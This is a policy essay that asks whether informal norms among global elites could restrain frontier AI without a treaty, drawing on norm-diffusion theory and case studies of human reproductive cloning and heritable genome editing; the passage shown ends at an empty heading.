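# Could informal norms among global elites slow frontier AI without a treaty?

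## How a norm can restrain a technology without a treaty

An informal elite norm is an expectation, shared by influential people in many countries, that people should not do a certain thing. Reputation and imitation, rather than a treaty, keep it in place. Reproductive cloning, which means making a baby with the same nuclear genes as an existing person, is a common example. No worldwide treaty forbids it, yet no country has set out to do it. Scholars of international politics have written about norms for decades, often in connection with war and human rights. More recently, some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether a norm could slow development of the most powerful systems even if governments never agree on a treaty.

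For several technologies, no country, or almost none, has broken the norm against using them. This seems surprising because countries compete. If one turns down a useful technology, its rivals gain by adopting it, and the more countries refuse, the more the remaining few stand to gain. With nearly two hundred countries, we might expect at least one to give in.

### Robin Hanson's answer

The economist Robin Hanson took up this puzzle in 2020 in *The World Forager Elite*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had been writing about *Where's My Flying Car?*, a book that blames a change in American attitudes for the stagnation of nuclear power and aviation. Hanson pointed out that even if this is right about America, it doesn't explain what happened in all the other countries. He also listed other fields where regulation is much the same around the world, such as radio. The United States at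 first treated radio frequencies roughly as property, but then Herbert Hoover pushed for nationalisation, and nearly every other country copied the new arrangement and kept it for decades. When Hanson wrote, almost all countries also obstructed public prediction markets, in which people bet on future events.

In Hanson's account, influential people around the world talk to one another and form a consensus. Experts take part, but elites often overrule them or favor the contrarians among them. Authorities then come under pressure to follow the consensus. Most do, because a regulator who departs from common practice and fails will be blamed far more than one who fails while following it. So regulators copy one another. If the elites change their minds, the authorities all change course at about the same time, as he thinks they did over lockdowns in early 2020.

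He compares this to the way bands of foragers settled their problems, hence the title. The band gossiped until it reached a view, and anyone who then refused to go along with it lost status. Nobody wrote down any rules, and everyone could speak, though a few prestigious people had much more influence than the rest. His argument doesn't depend on the comparison.

The argument does depend on the step about blame, which has some independent support. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that company managers who care about their reputations can rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information, even though the result is bad for society. Regulators' incentives are probably even more lopsided. An official who is alone in permitting something that then kills people can expect an inquiry, but if that official and every counterpart abroad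 refuse something useful, most of the people it would have helped will never find out.

If Hanson is right, policy should vary more over time than between countries, and he thinks it does. A norm of this kind that restrains a technology should survive a single defector, because an actor who does what the norm forbids while others hold back gets all the blame. It should be much weaker when fashion changes, since nothing keeps any one country following the norm once the others abandon it.

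He also relays a remark from John Nye, a fellow economist, that when a technology is new, only a few countries may be able to pursue it, and those countries set the first standards. Other countries become able to pursue it later, but by then their regulators are reluctant to defy a standard that most of the world has adopted. On this view, the early adopters temporarily have influence out of proportion to their number.

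Hanson thinks all this is harmful because the world listens too little to its best experts and tries too few policies to learn which of them work, leaving options that might be valuable untested anywhere. In *Staying Like Foragers*, published on Overcoming Bias in 2026, he lists AI with nuclear technology and genetic engineering among the supposed dangers that elites have greatly over-regulated. In *Why Excess Regulation*, on the same blog in June 2026, he adds that governments adapt slowly and markets adapt fast, so letting governments steer markets is generally a mistake. Hanson has described the mechanism more clearly than anyone else, but he wants less of it. Someone who wants to restrain AI can accept his account of the mechanism and still reject his verdict, because experiments are valuable when a failed one hurts only the country that ran it, and uniform caution looks much better if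 a single failure could hurt everybody.

A more serious problem is that Hanson gives little evidence. The 2020 post lists cases where countries agree, but one could also list cases where they do not. Countries differ widely on genetically modified crops and assisted dying, for instance, and the account does not explain why the world's elites never reached a single view on those. Some of his readers objected that aviation rules follow crashes and the anger of bereaved families, with no elite conversation required. His one quantitative test, in *Staying Like Foragers*, does not help much, because it concerns cultural drift in general and does not show that regulators copy one another. He asked three language models to list cultural changes in the West and score each as a move towards forager or farmer ways. For the last century, 89% of the changes they could classify went towards the forager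 side.

### Other reasons why policies look alike

Political scientists use the term policy diffusion for the spread of a policy from one government to another by copying, pressure or learning. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011), a review of the field, groups the explanations into four theories. A government may adopt a policy because expert communities and international organisations define what a proper country does, because powerful states use threats and aid, because it is competing for investment and exports, or because it has learned from other countries. Hanson's account fits the first theory, except that his elites push the experts aside. Three rival explanations matter most for technologies that nearly everyone has refused.

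The simplest explanation for governments adopting the same policy is that it is the best one and each government has worked this out. Hanson replies that many common policies look plainly wrong on close study, and that regulators sometimes all switch at once without strong new evidence. His first point depends on his own opinions about policy, but the second is stronger. It also fits what Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons concluded from a set of studies of economic policy: learning in the textbook sense requires more information and better inference than governments can manage, while competition and emulation both have strong support as explanations. In this case, though, competition should work against shared restraint by tempting countries to take up what their rivals refuse.

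Between 1970 and 2000, rich countries adopted many of the same environmental rules even where nothing obliged them to. Hungary, for instance, copied Germany's limits on the heavy metals that factories may discharge into rivers and lakes. *Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) tracked forty policies in twenty-four industrialised countries over this period and scored the similarity of each of the 276 pairs of countries from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical policies). The average score rose from 0.04 to 0.56 across all the policies, and from 0.05 to 0.45 among those that no binding international rule required. Part of the rise is an artefact, since few countries had any environmental policy in 1970 and the scoring treats two countries without a policy as dissimilar. Competition did not drag standards down, and they became much stricter over the thirty years.

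The cause of the convergence is less clear. Holzinger and colleagues measured how long and how closely pairs of countries had been in contact through international organisations. Across all the policies together, this contact predicted convergence, and they rate its effect as being as important as that of binding rules. But the effect was no longer statistically significant for the non-binding policies alone, which are the closest to an informal norm. Contact also seemed to spread policies without spreading their exact strictness. The study therefore gives Hanson good evidence that countries converged, but rather weak evidence that talk was the cause.

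Another possible explanation is that a great power pressured everyone else to comply. Hanson grants that this may be true of nuclear power, because the technology is so close to nuclear weapons. But it cannot be true in general. Petrova studied the treaties against land mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed both, and she argues that such opposition can even help a norm spread. Most countries could give up land mines while the largest military powers kept theirs, and many civilians were safer as a result. This is less encouraging for AI, because if only the great powers can build a technology, a norm that only other countries accept will not restrain anyone.

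Finally, perhaps few countries could have built the technology anyway, in which case the supposed worldwide refusal was really a decision by two or three of them. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), from the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar argument. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. Such clusters are difficult to build, so when regulation crushes one, it does not normally reappear abroad, and countries that flout international norms tend not to attract innovators. But once a technology exists, other countries can see that it works and how, so a government can prevent an invention much more easily than it can prevent the spread of one.

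This explains a lot about expensive, difficult technologies but nothing about prediction markets or radio licences, which any middling country could have handled differently at little cost. I don't think a single explanation fits every case. In practice the explanations combine. A few capable countries hold back for their own reasons, perhaps under pressure, and the rest imitate them without having faced the choice themselves.

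### Coordination without an agreement

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, applied this line of thought to AI in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Much coordination happens without an explicit, central agreement, she observed, whereas people who dismiss the idea of slowing AI tend to picture one that includes every country and that each party always has an incentive to betray. Hardly anyone in the world eats sand, because hardly anyone would gain by it. Nobody wears Victorian dress, although plenty of people find it handsomer than modern clothes, because it would now be weird. People enforce rules about acceptable speech partly for fear of what will happen to them if they don't, so the rules can outlive most of the sincere belief in them.

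Grace then lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics seem to have slowed drastically. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. To her knowledge, countries also barely pursue the genetic manipulation of humans, even though it would make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to avoid it. This is convergent restraint, in which many countries or firms hold back from the same thing without having agreed to do so. She suggests that similar rules can develop separately because governments have similar interests or because social pressure crosses borders.

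She also doubts that economic incentives are as irresistible as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

The everyday examples show that coordination can take many forms, but not which form it would take for AI. The sand case applies to AI only if the people who could build a dangerous system believe it would hurt them too, and they may well expect to profit. People lose little by giving up Victorian dress. The speech rules most closely resemble Hanson's regulators, since both depend on fear of standing out. They are also the example in which a norm can survive with few real believers.

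### How a norm spreads

Hanson and Grace say little about where norms come from. The standard account is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity and describes a life cycle in three stages.

In the first stage, emergence, committed individuals whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. For example, after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Swiss banker Henry Dunant campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals, and helped to found what became the Red Cross. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and usually need some states to take up the cause.

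If enough states do so, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. Governments then adopt the norm even where no domestic movement demands it, because they want to belong and to be seen as legitimate by other governments and their own citizens, and because their leaders want people to think well of them. With women's suffrage, it took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to grant women the vote, but about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

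In the last stage, internalisation, people stop debating the norm and follow it out of habit, and professions teach it to new members. A taboo is an internalised norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it and disgrace anyone who does.

Many norms never reach the tipping point. The campaign against alcohol failed to, though it involved many of the same people as the suffrage campaign. Finnemore and Sikkink report that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm, but they admit that nobody can predict when or where it will happen. Some states also matter more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, and for a technology the critical states are the ones able to build it. Norms also seem to do better when they are clear and specific, or when they prohibit bodily harm to innocent people,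 especially if the chain from cause to harm is short.

In their account, observers can also detect a norm by looking for excuses. When the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in Korea, the explanation was evidence of a norm against mines, because without one the United States would have had nothing to explain.

### Norms, treaties, laws and pledges

A treaty binds the states that consent to it. A national law binds people in one country, and courts and police enforce it. A voluntary pledge is a promise by a company or government, which can usually take it back. No courts or police enforce an informal norm, but it puts pressure even on people who never agreed to it. People who break it lose standing, and perhaps their funding or their job. Since a norm has no official text, people can disagree about what exactly it forbids.

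Restraint without a treaty can still involve a great deal of law, because norms often end up in national law. Women's suffrage spread through national laws, one country at a time, and the cascade began before any international rule required it. Finnemore and Sikkink note that writing a norm down settles what counts as a violation and helps others coordinate their disapproval. The norm explains why so many countries passed similar laws, and the laws restrain people who don't care about the norm. Since the effects of norms and laws are hard to tell apart, the best evidence for a norm's influence comes from countries that held back even though they had a weak law or none.

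### Frontier AI and five questions for each case

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies do this work, including the leading American ones, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese competitors such as Alibaba and Moonshot. AI Impacts argued in 2023 that this concentration makes restraint easier, since few actors need to coordinate and the computing power they use is expensive and fairly easy to track. It also listed reasons AI might be harder to restrain than older technologies: researchers can work remotely, anyone can transmit finished software, and whoever adopts powerful AI may gain an enormous economic advantage. The frontier also moves, so a norm against crossing it would need a fixed line that people in several countries could recognise.

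Five questions help determine whether the older cases tell us anything about AI. The first is what people gave up, because giving up something nobody wanted much proves little. The second is who held back, because restraint by countries that had the means to go ahead is much stronger evidence than restraint by countries that didn't. The third is whether reputation, money, law, or pressure from a great power enforced the restraint. The fourth is how long it lasted. AI Impacts found that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about fifty years, which would be a very long time in AI. The fifth is what broke the norm, if anything did. A norm can become stronger when everyone punishes a lone defector, but it may collapse within weeks if the elites who upheld it change their minds.

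## Human reproductive cloning: a norm that has held since 1997

On 23 February 1997 the press learned that scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult animal. Dolly was the first mammal cloned this way, and within days politicians were talking about human cloning.

The method is somatic cell nuclear transfer. A researcher removes the nucleus of an egg, which holds almost all of its DNA, then fuses the emptied egg with an ordinary body cell from the animal to be copied and gives it an electric jolt. If this works, the egg starts to divide as though a sperm had fertilised it, and the researcher transfers the embryo to the womb of a surrogate mother. The method seldom worked, and the Stanford law professor Henry Greely, in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020), puts the number of failed attempts before Dolly the sheep at 250. But fertility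 clinics already knew how to collect human eggs and transfer human embryos, so human cloning seemed close.

In research cloning, also known as therapeutic cloning, researchers take stem cells from the embryo after five or six days instead of transferring it to a womb. They hoped to grow tissue for transplants from these cells, since a patient's immune system should accept cells that carry the patient's own DNA. Taking the cells destroys the embryo, so people who believe that human life begins at fertilisation object to research cloning as well.

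### A quick consensus

US President Bill Clinton soon called human cloning "morally unacceptable", and Britain's fertility regulator announced that it would not license any treatment using the technique, according to *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning*, an article on teaching law. Argentina's president banned human cloning research by decree on 7 March, twelve days after the news broke. In Washington, a Republican congressman introduced the first bill against human cloning at about the same time.

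International bodies then opposed reproductive cloning too. In November 1997 the members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, adopted a non-binding declaration on the human genome. Article 11, reprinted in UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008), says states should not permit practices contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning. In 1998 the Council of Europe added a ban to its convention on biomedicine. The ban binds states that ratify it, but only 23 of the council's 47 members had done so by 2016, Langlois reports in *The global governance of human cloning* (2017). Sixty-three science academies, many of them from developing countries, also urged the United Nations to ban reproductive cloning everywhere but exempt research cloning, Lorenzi reported in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*.

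All these people were condemning something that nobody had yet tried. Their agreement closely resembles the elite consensus that Hanson describes, but it is poor evidence that governments were copying one another, because they also shared a good reason and could have reached the same view independently. According to Langlois, supporters and opponents of cloning mostly agreed that an attempt would be unethical for the time being, given the record in animals and the risks to mother and child.

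### How the treaty failed

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning that would leave research cloning for later. Both had already banned research cloning at home, but they thought a treaty covering it would never get enough support. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* describes how the plan failed. The United States, Spain and the Vatican wanted to ban both kinds of cloning, and by the autumn of 2002 about forty countries agreed with them, enough to prevent a consensus. They feared a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would amount to endorsing research cloning. Britain, China, Singapore and Sweden were uncomfortable with a complete ban. Early in 2003 the German parliament told its delegation to change its position, since many members disliked sponsoring a treaty that seemed to tolerate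 research Germany prohibited.

The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records that by late 2003 two blocs had put rival texts before the committee. One bloc included Costa Rica and the United States, and the other included Belgium, Britain, China and Japan. On 6 November Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, ending hopes of a binding treaty.

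The General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which it adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Seven more delegations, including Russia's, later said they had meant to vote in favour. The declaration asks states to ban human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life, so each government can decide how much cloning that covers. Britain's ambassador called the declaration ambiguous, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban*.

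Britain, China, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea voted against the declaration to defend research cloning, not to keep open the option of cloning babies. Britain had made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, punishable by up to ten years in prison, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* lists India, Japan and South Korea among the countries that ban it.

UNESCO tried again a few years later. Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, describes a working group that kept changing its position. It recommended a treaty in 2008, decided in 2009 that more dialogue would be enough, and recommended a treaty again in 2010. By then Germany and Brazil considered a treaty premature, and one committee member asked why they had thought it timely in 2001. In 2011 the committee's chair said that agreement would always be impossible because the real dispute was about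 the status of the early embryo, and UNESCO dropped the matter. Its members were more favourable to a ban by 2015, but no treaty has followed.

None of this seems to have hurt the norm. A treaty needed a single text, and nobody could write one that dealt with cloned babies without also taking a position on cloning embryos for research. The norm needed no agreed text, so a Catholic government and a British stem cell researcher could condemn cloned babies for different reasons without settling their disagreement about embryos. The norm also had an unusually clear line, which was placing a cloned embryo in a womb. Under Australian law, a scientist with a licence may create a cloned human embryo, but anyone who places it in a body faces fifteen years in prison.

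### Where no law forbids it

By November 2007 over fifty countries had banned human cloning, according to JURIST's *UN group calls for human cloning ban* (2007). About 140 UN members, many of them in Africa, had no law against reproductive cloning, as the Progress Educational Trust's *UN report calls for worldwide ban on human cloning* noted. Not all of these countries were permissive, because some relied on guidelines or official statements instead of laws. China, for example, had declared that it would not allow reproductive cloning, but it made implanting a cloned embryo a crime only in 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

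The United States has never passed a federal law against cloning, although members of both parties introduced bills after Dolly, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. State laws range from Arizona's ban on all human cloning, in place since 2010, to no law against it in Alabama and Alaska, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*. Americans are still not entirely free to clone a baby, because the Food and Drug Administration has intervened without a cloning statute.

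### The people who said they would do it

The Raëlians, a religious movement, believed that aliens had commanded them to clone human beings. About three months after the news of Dolly, they founded Clonaid to do so, under the biochemist Brigitte Boisselier. The Food and Drug Administration stopped work at their laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, and Clonaid moved to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002 it announced that the first cloned baby, Eve, had been born the day before, and by 2004 it was claiming fourteen clones. It never let anybody test them, citing the families' privacy, and few people believed it.

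Greely describes others who made similar promises. Richard Seed, a physicist, got a lot of press for his plans but apparently did nothing. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they would produce a clone within two years. Both later claimed pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. Some advocates of cloning hoped to succeed before a worldwide ban was imposed, because they believed opposition would soften once people saw a healthy child.

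The most damaging false claim came from a respected laboratory. In March 2004 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported in *Science* that his team had cloned human embryos and obtained stem cells from them. A year later he reported eleven more stem cell lines, made from 185 eggs. By December 2005 investigators had shown that the work was fraudulent. Hwang wanted stem cells, not babies, so he did not break the norm against reproductive cloning. But for almost two years scientists seemed to have solved the hardest part of human cloning, when they were still far from doing so.

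Many informed people expected the norm to fail. In 2007 Brendan Tobin, a barrister who had worked on a UN University report about cloning, told the news agency IPS that human clones were "absolutely inevitable". Nineteen years later there is still no evidence that anyone has made one, as Lin notes in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (2026).

### Was it the norm or the difficulty?

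For more than half of this time, probably nobody could have cloned a person. Primate eggs were much harder to work with than sheep eggs, and the fused cells divided a few times and died. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University used more than 15,000 monkey eggs. In 2007 it obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos but could not produce a baby monkey. In 2013 the team first cloned human embryos that lived long enough to yield stem cells. It repeated this with cells from adults the next year, and other laboratories soon confirmed the work.

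So the first sixteen years of restraint provide little evidence of the norm's strength. Seed, Antinori, Zavos and Clonaid all promised to clone a human during those years, when they had almost no chance of succeeding.

The years since 2013 are better evidence. Mitalipov and the scientists who replicated his results had cloned human embryos, and a willing fertility doctor could have transferred one to a woman's uterus in an ordinary procedure. As far as Greely could tell, nobody tried. In January 2018, Qiang Sun, Zhen Liu and their colleagues in China announced the birth of two macaques, the first cloned monkeys. About 80 cloned embryos had led to six pregnancies and two live births. If human cloning had the same success rate, one baby would take about 40 embryos and three pregnancies, two of which would fail.

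Human cloning would probably go worse than the macaque cloning did, at least for anyone who wanted a copy of an adult. The macaques came from fetal cells, as did the monkeys researchers have cloned since. Dolly came from an adult cell, but no cloned primate has yet. Greely's essay doesn't mention this, which makes human cloning sound closer than it was.

Greely was most puzzled that people had stopped even announcing plans to clone someone. Many had promised to do it when it was impossible, but the promises stopped once it became conceivable. Most of the bans are older than the announcements, so laws do not explain the change. Greely admitted that he did not know the reason and asked readers for suggestions.

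Low demand must be part of why the norm has held, since countries gave up very little by refusing to clone people. Where the law allows animal cloning, companies survive by cloning dogs and livestock, and a champion polo team has ridden cloned ponies for years, but the markets are small. Most people who want a child can have one by other means, and a government that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for adults who might turn out quite different from the originals.

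However, low demand explains the lack of a cloning industry better than it explains the lack of a single attempt. One attempt would need only one rich customer and a few skilled people. Greely points out that there are still bereaved parents, egocentric billionaires and young scientists who hope for fame. In late 2018, the same year the cloned macaques were announced, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had broken the related norm against heritable genome editing, so strong disapproval does not deter everyone.

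The failure rate would put off most of the people such a customer would have to hire. They would need many eggs and several surrogates, most of whom would lose their pregnancies, and they would have to keep all of it secret. This risk justifies the ban, but it is also partly a result of the norm. Animal cloners say their methods keep getting safer and more effective with practice, and nobody gets any practice at bringing a cloned human embryo to term.

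Meanwhile, a substitute removed the main respectable reason to work on human cloning. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, and in 2007 he and James Thomson each did the same with human cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells carry the patient's own DNA, as cells from a cloned embryo would, but making them requires no eggs and destroys no embryos. Even people who like the idea of being cloned can now settle for them. When the longevity enthusiast Bryan Johnson announced in July 2026 that he had cloned himself "as a newborn", he had only had some of his cells reprogrammed, as Landymore explains in *Bryan Johnson Says He’s Cloned Himself “As a Newborn”* (2026).

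That leaves disgust, which is the hardest to measure. It could explain why people stopped announcing plans to clone humans. Low demand and technical difficulty should not have stopped them, because announcing a plan is easy and won Clonaid attention all over the world. But the silence may have a more ordinary explanation. After the Eve and Hwang hoaxes, journalists had good reason to ignore the next person who promised a clone, and Greely says that people had stopped listening to Zavos well before he stopped talking. Genome editing had also become the more exciting story.

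Technical difficulty was probably the main barrier to cloning a person until 2013, and the norm has mattered more since then. But the norm only had to deter a small number of specialists who had careers to lose and little to gain. The best evidence that it did so comes from China between 2018 and 2021. A laboratory there had cloned monkeys and the country had no criminal law against cloning a person, yet as far as anyone knows nobody tried. Three years is a short test, though, and the technique was still bad enough to deter even a scientist with no ethical objections.

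### R3 Bio and the "brainless clones"

In March 2026 the Californian startup R3 Bio ended several years of secrecy and told Wired that it wanted to replace laboratory animals with monkey "organ sacks". These would have all the typical organs except a brain, so they could feel no pain. The company's long-term goal was a human version that could supply tissues and organs (Mullin, *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow 'Organ Sacks' to Replace Animal Testing*, 2026). Its investors included the billionaire Tim Draper.

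A week later MIT Technology Review reported that the company's founder, John Schloendorn, had for years been privately pitching a more drastic idea, which was to clone human bodies without brains as spares. An old or ill person might one day have their brain moved into one. The company denied that Schloendorn had ever made any statement about non-sentient human clones carried by surrogates, and called any allegation of an intent to create human clones "categorically false". But a cofounder, Alice Gilman, added that the team reserved the right to hold "hypothetical futuristic discussions", according to Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies to Transfer Your Brain Into*. A later statement on the company's website said that it worked with microscopic structures in cell culture and not with live primates. *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (Improbable Research, 2026)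 pointed out that the statement did not address whether the reports were accurate.

Finnemore and Sikkink advised looking for excuses, and this case has plenty. If the reports are right, Schloendorn made his pitch behind closed doors for years, and the company chose to introduce itself to the public with monkeys. When the story came out, the company denied having intended any human cloning rather than defending it, although it had not been accused of making a clone and would probably have broken no federal cloning law by talking about one. People in the business evidently still believe that an open plan to clone human beings would ruin them.

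The norm did not stop the idea from circulating among investors, and the idea avoids some of the usual objections to cloning. Many of these concern the child, who might suffer from poor health or from living in the shadow of the original. A body that never has a brain cannot suffer in either way. Respectable scientists already discuss something similar in public. In *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi (2025) considered growing human "bodyoids" from stem cells, with no capacity for consciousness, and saw both great medical promise and substantial ethical concerns.

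The technical obstacles are still enormous. Jose Cibelli, who was among the first to try to clone human embryos, told MIT Technology Review that artificial wombs remain science fiction, so somebody would have to persuade a woman to carry an abnormal fetus. He also cited the law, safety and the "yuck factor" as obstacles. But while the cloners of 2002 could offer only a baby, a working spare body might give rich and elderly people many more years of life, so refusing it would mean giving up something they badly want.

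## Heritable genome editing: one breach, then commercial pressure

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm and using it for a pregnancy, so that the child and any descendants inherit the change. As with reproductive cloning, most governments and scientists condemn it, although no worldwide treaty forbids it. But He Jiankui broke this norm, announcing in November 2018 the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. Since 2025, several American startups have talked openly about doing the same thing more carefully.

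The core norm forbids only starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though news reports sometimes suggest it is broader. Researchers in several countries edit human embryos in a dish, watch them for up to a week or so and then destroy them. Some people object to this research too, but it doesn't break the core norm.

### Why embryos are hard to edit

CRISPR, which scientists turned into an editing tool in 2012, uses a short piece of RNA to guide a cutting protein, usually Cas9, to a chosen stretch of DNA. Cas9 cuts both strands there, and the cell repairs the break. Researchers can supply a template for the cell to copy, but the repair may delete or add some DNA instead. Doctors already use CRISPR on patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023. These treatments change somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction, so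 patients do not pass the changes on to their children.

Early embryos are bad at repairing cuts through both strands of DNA. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried CRISPR on embryos that had inherited a mutation for blindness from their fathers. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the entire chromosome, as Zimmer (2026) recounted in the New York Times. Base editing, which David Liu of Harvard and his colleagues introduced in 2016, nicks only one strand and changes a single letter of the DNA, so the cell never has to rejoin a broken chromosome.

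Neither tool solves mosaicism, in which some of an embryo's cells have the intended edit and others have no edit or a different one. This often happens because the fertilised egg has already copied its chromosomes by the time the editor arrives. The editor must then change four copies of the gene instead of two, and if it misses one, the egg's daughter cells will differ. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* explains that a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and these may look correct while others have serious errors. In 2020 a commission of the US national academies and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a way to check every cell before a pregnancy.

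### A norm that said "not yet"

In April 2015 Junjiu Huang and his colleagues in Guangzhou reported the first edited human embryos. They used embryos that could never have become babies, because each had an extra set of chromosomes. Cas9 cut the right gene in just 28 of the 54 embryos they tested, and only a few of those took up the replacement DNA. Huang said *Nature* and *Science* had both rejected the paper, partly on ethical grounds.

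Rumours of such work had already alarmed people developing gene therapies for patients. In March 2015 Edward Lanphier, Fyodor Urnov and three colleagues published *Don't edit the human germ line* in *Nature*, asking scientists to stop even the laboratory research. They worried about safety and ethics, but also that a public outcry over embryo editing would damage their own field, so some of the norm's first campaigners had a business reason to support it.

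That December the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held the first International Summit on Human Gene Editing in Washington. Its chair, David Baltimore, had helped organise the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. The organisers approved of laboratory research but said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the particular use.

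This was more a moratorium than a taboo, because it set conditions under which scientists could go ahead. Over the next three years the conditions loosened. In 2017 the US national academies concluded that clinical trials might be permissible one day for serious diseases, under strict oversight, and did not require a consensus in society first. In July 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an influential British body, found that heritable editing could be morally acceptable in some circumstances, though, like the academies, it did not think anyone was ready to try it.

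### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, who worked at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The children had little to gain, since clinics can already wash sperm so that an infected father does not pass on the virus. The experiment also went poorly by its own standard, because the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and the data he presented suggested mosaicism (a mix of genetically different cells).

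The news broke on 25 November 2018, two days before the second international summit opened in Hong Kong, where He Jiankui was due to speak. The organisers called the work irresponsible. More than a hundred Chinese scientists called it crazy in a signed letter, and his university soon dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. The case also revealed that a third edited child had been born, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

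Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plan or the pregnancy. Some tried to talk him out of it, but none raised the alarm in public. The Associated Press reported in 2019 that Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, had told him by email that he would rather not hear any more about it. A norm that depends on reputation works only if someone tells others about violations, and the people best placed to do that chose not to. Disapproval had an effect only after the babies were born.

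### Did the breach weaken the norm?

The legal consequences mostly strengthened the norm against heritable genome editing. China had forbidden the procedure since 2003, but only in guidelines that carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors had to charge He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. China's 2021 law against implanting cloned embryos also covers edited ones. In 2024 its science ministry issued ethical guidelines that rule out clinical research on heritable editing.

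A second potential defector tested the norm in June 2019, when the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov told *Nature* that he planned to edit CCR5 in embryos and implant them. He later proposed to correct a form of inherited deafness instead. Russian law on this was unclear. That autumn the health ministry said that any clinical use would be premature, citing the World Health Organization's position, and Rebrikov never announced a pregnancy. This is close to what Hanson's account predicts, since a regulator with no clear rule of its own followed respectable opinion abroad.

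American politicians had a similar chance to reconsider. In May 2019 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives left a ban on trials of edited embryos out of a spending bill. The full committee put it back two weeks later. Arguing for removing the ban would have been harder with the twins so recently in the news.

The breach also weakened the norm somewhat. Within days of the announcement, a fertility clinic in Dubai asked He Jiankui for training in embryo editing, STAT reported in 2019. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that the experiment had produced three "healthy, beautiful babies". No independent doctor has evaluated them. Even so, Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that some people think the absence of reported problems shows that embryo editing is safe.

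Scientists also disagreed about whether to call their restraint a moratorium. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He Jiankui but said in the same statement that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including two of the inventors of CRISPR editing, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years. Others preferred strict criteria, partly because they thought a moratorium would be hard to enforce and to lift. The third summit, in London in 2023, again found that the evidence of safety and the public debate were both insufficient.

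On balance, the breach strengthened the norm for several years. As far as anyone knows, nobody outside He Jiankui's project has started a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the eight years since. This is better evidence that a norm can work than the record on cloning, because technical difficulty explains much less of the restraint. Many laboratories could have repeated He's experiment and chose not to. Crude embryo editing has been possible since 2015, and He showed that a small team and an ordinary fertility clinic could take it as far as a birth.

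But the punishment did not change the norm's justification, which is that editing is too dangerous for now. The norm therefore weakens whenever the tools improve, and it allows the laboratory research that improves them. Cloning is different because its worst dangers appear during pregnancy, where nobody is allowed to experiment.

### What enforces it

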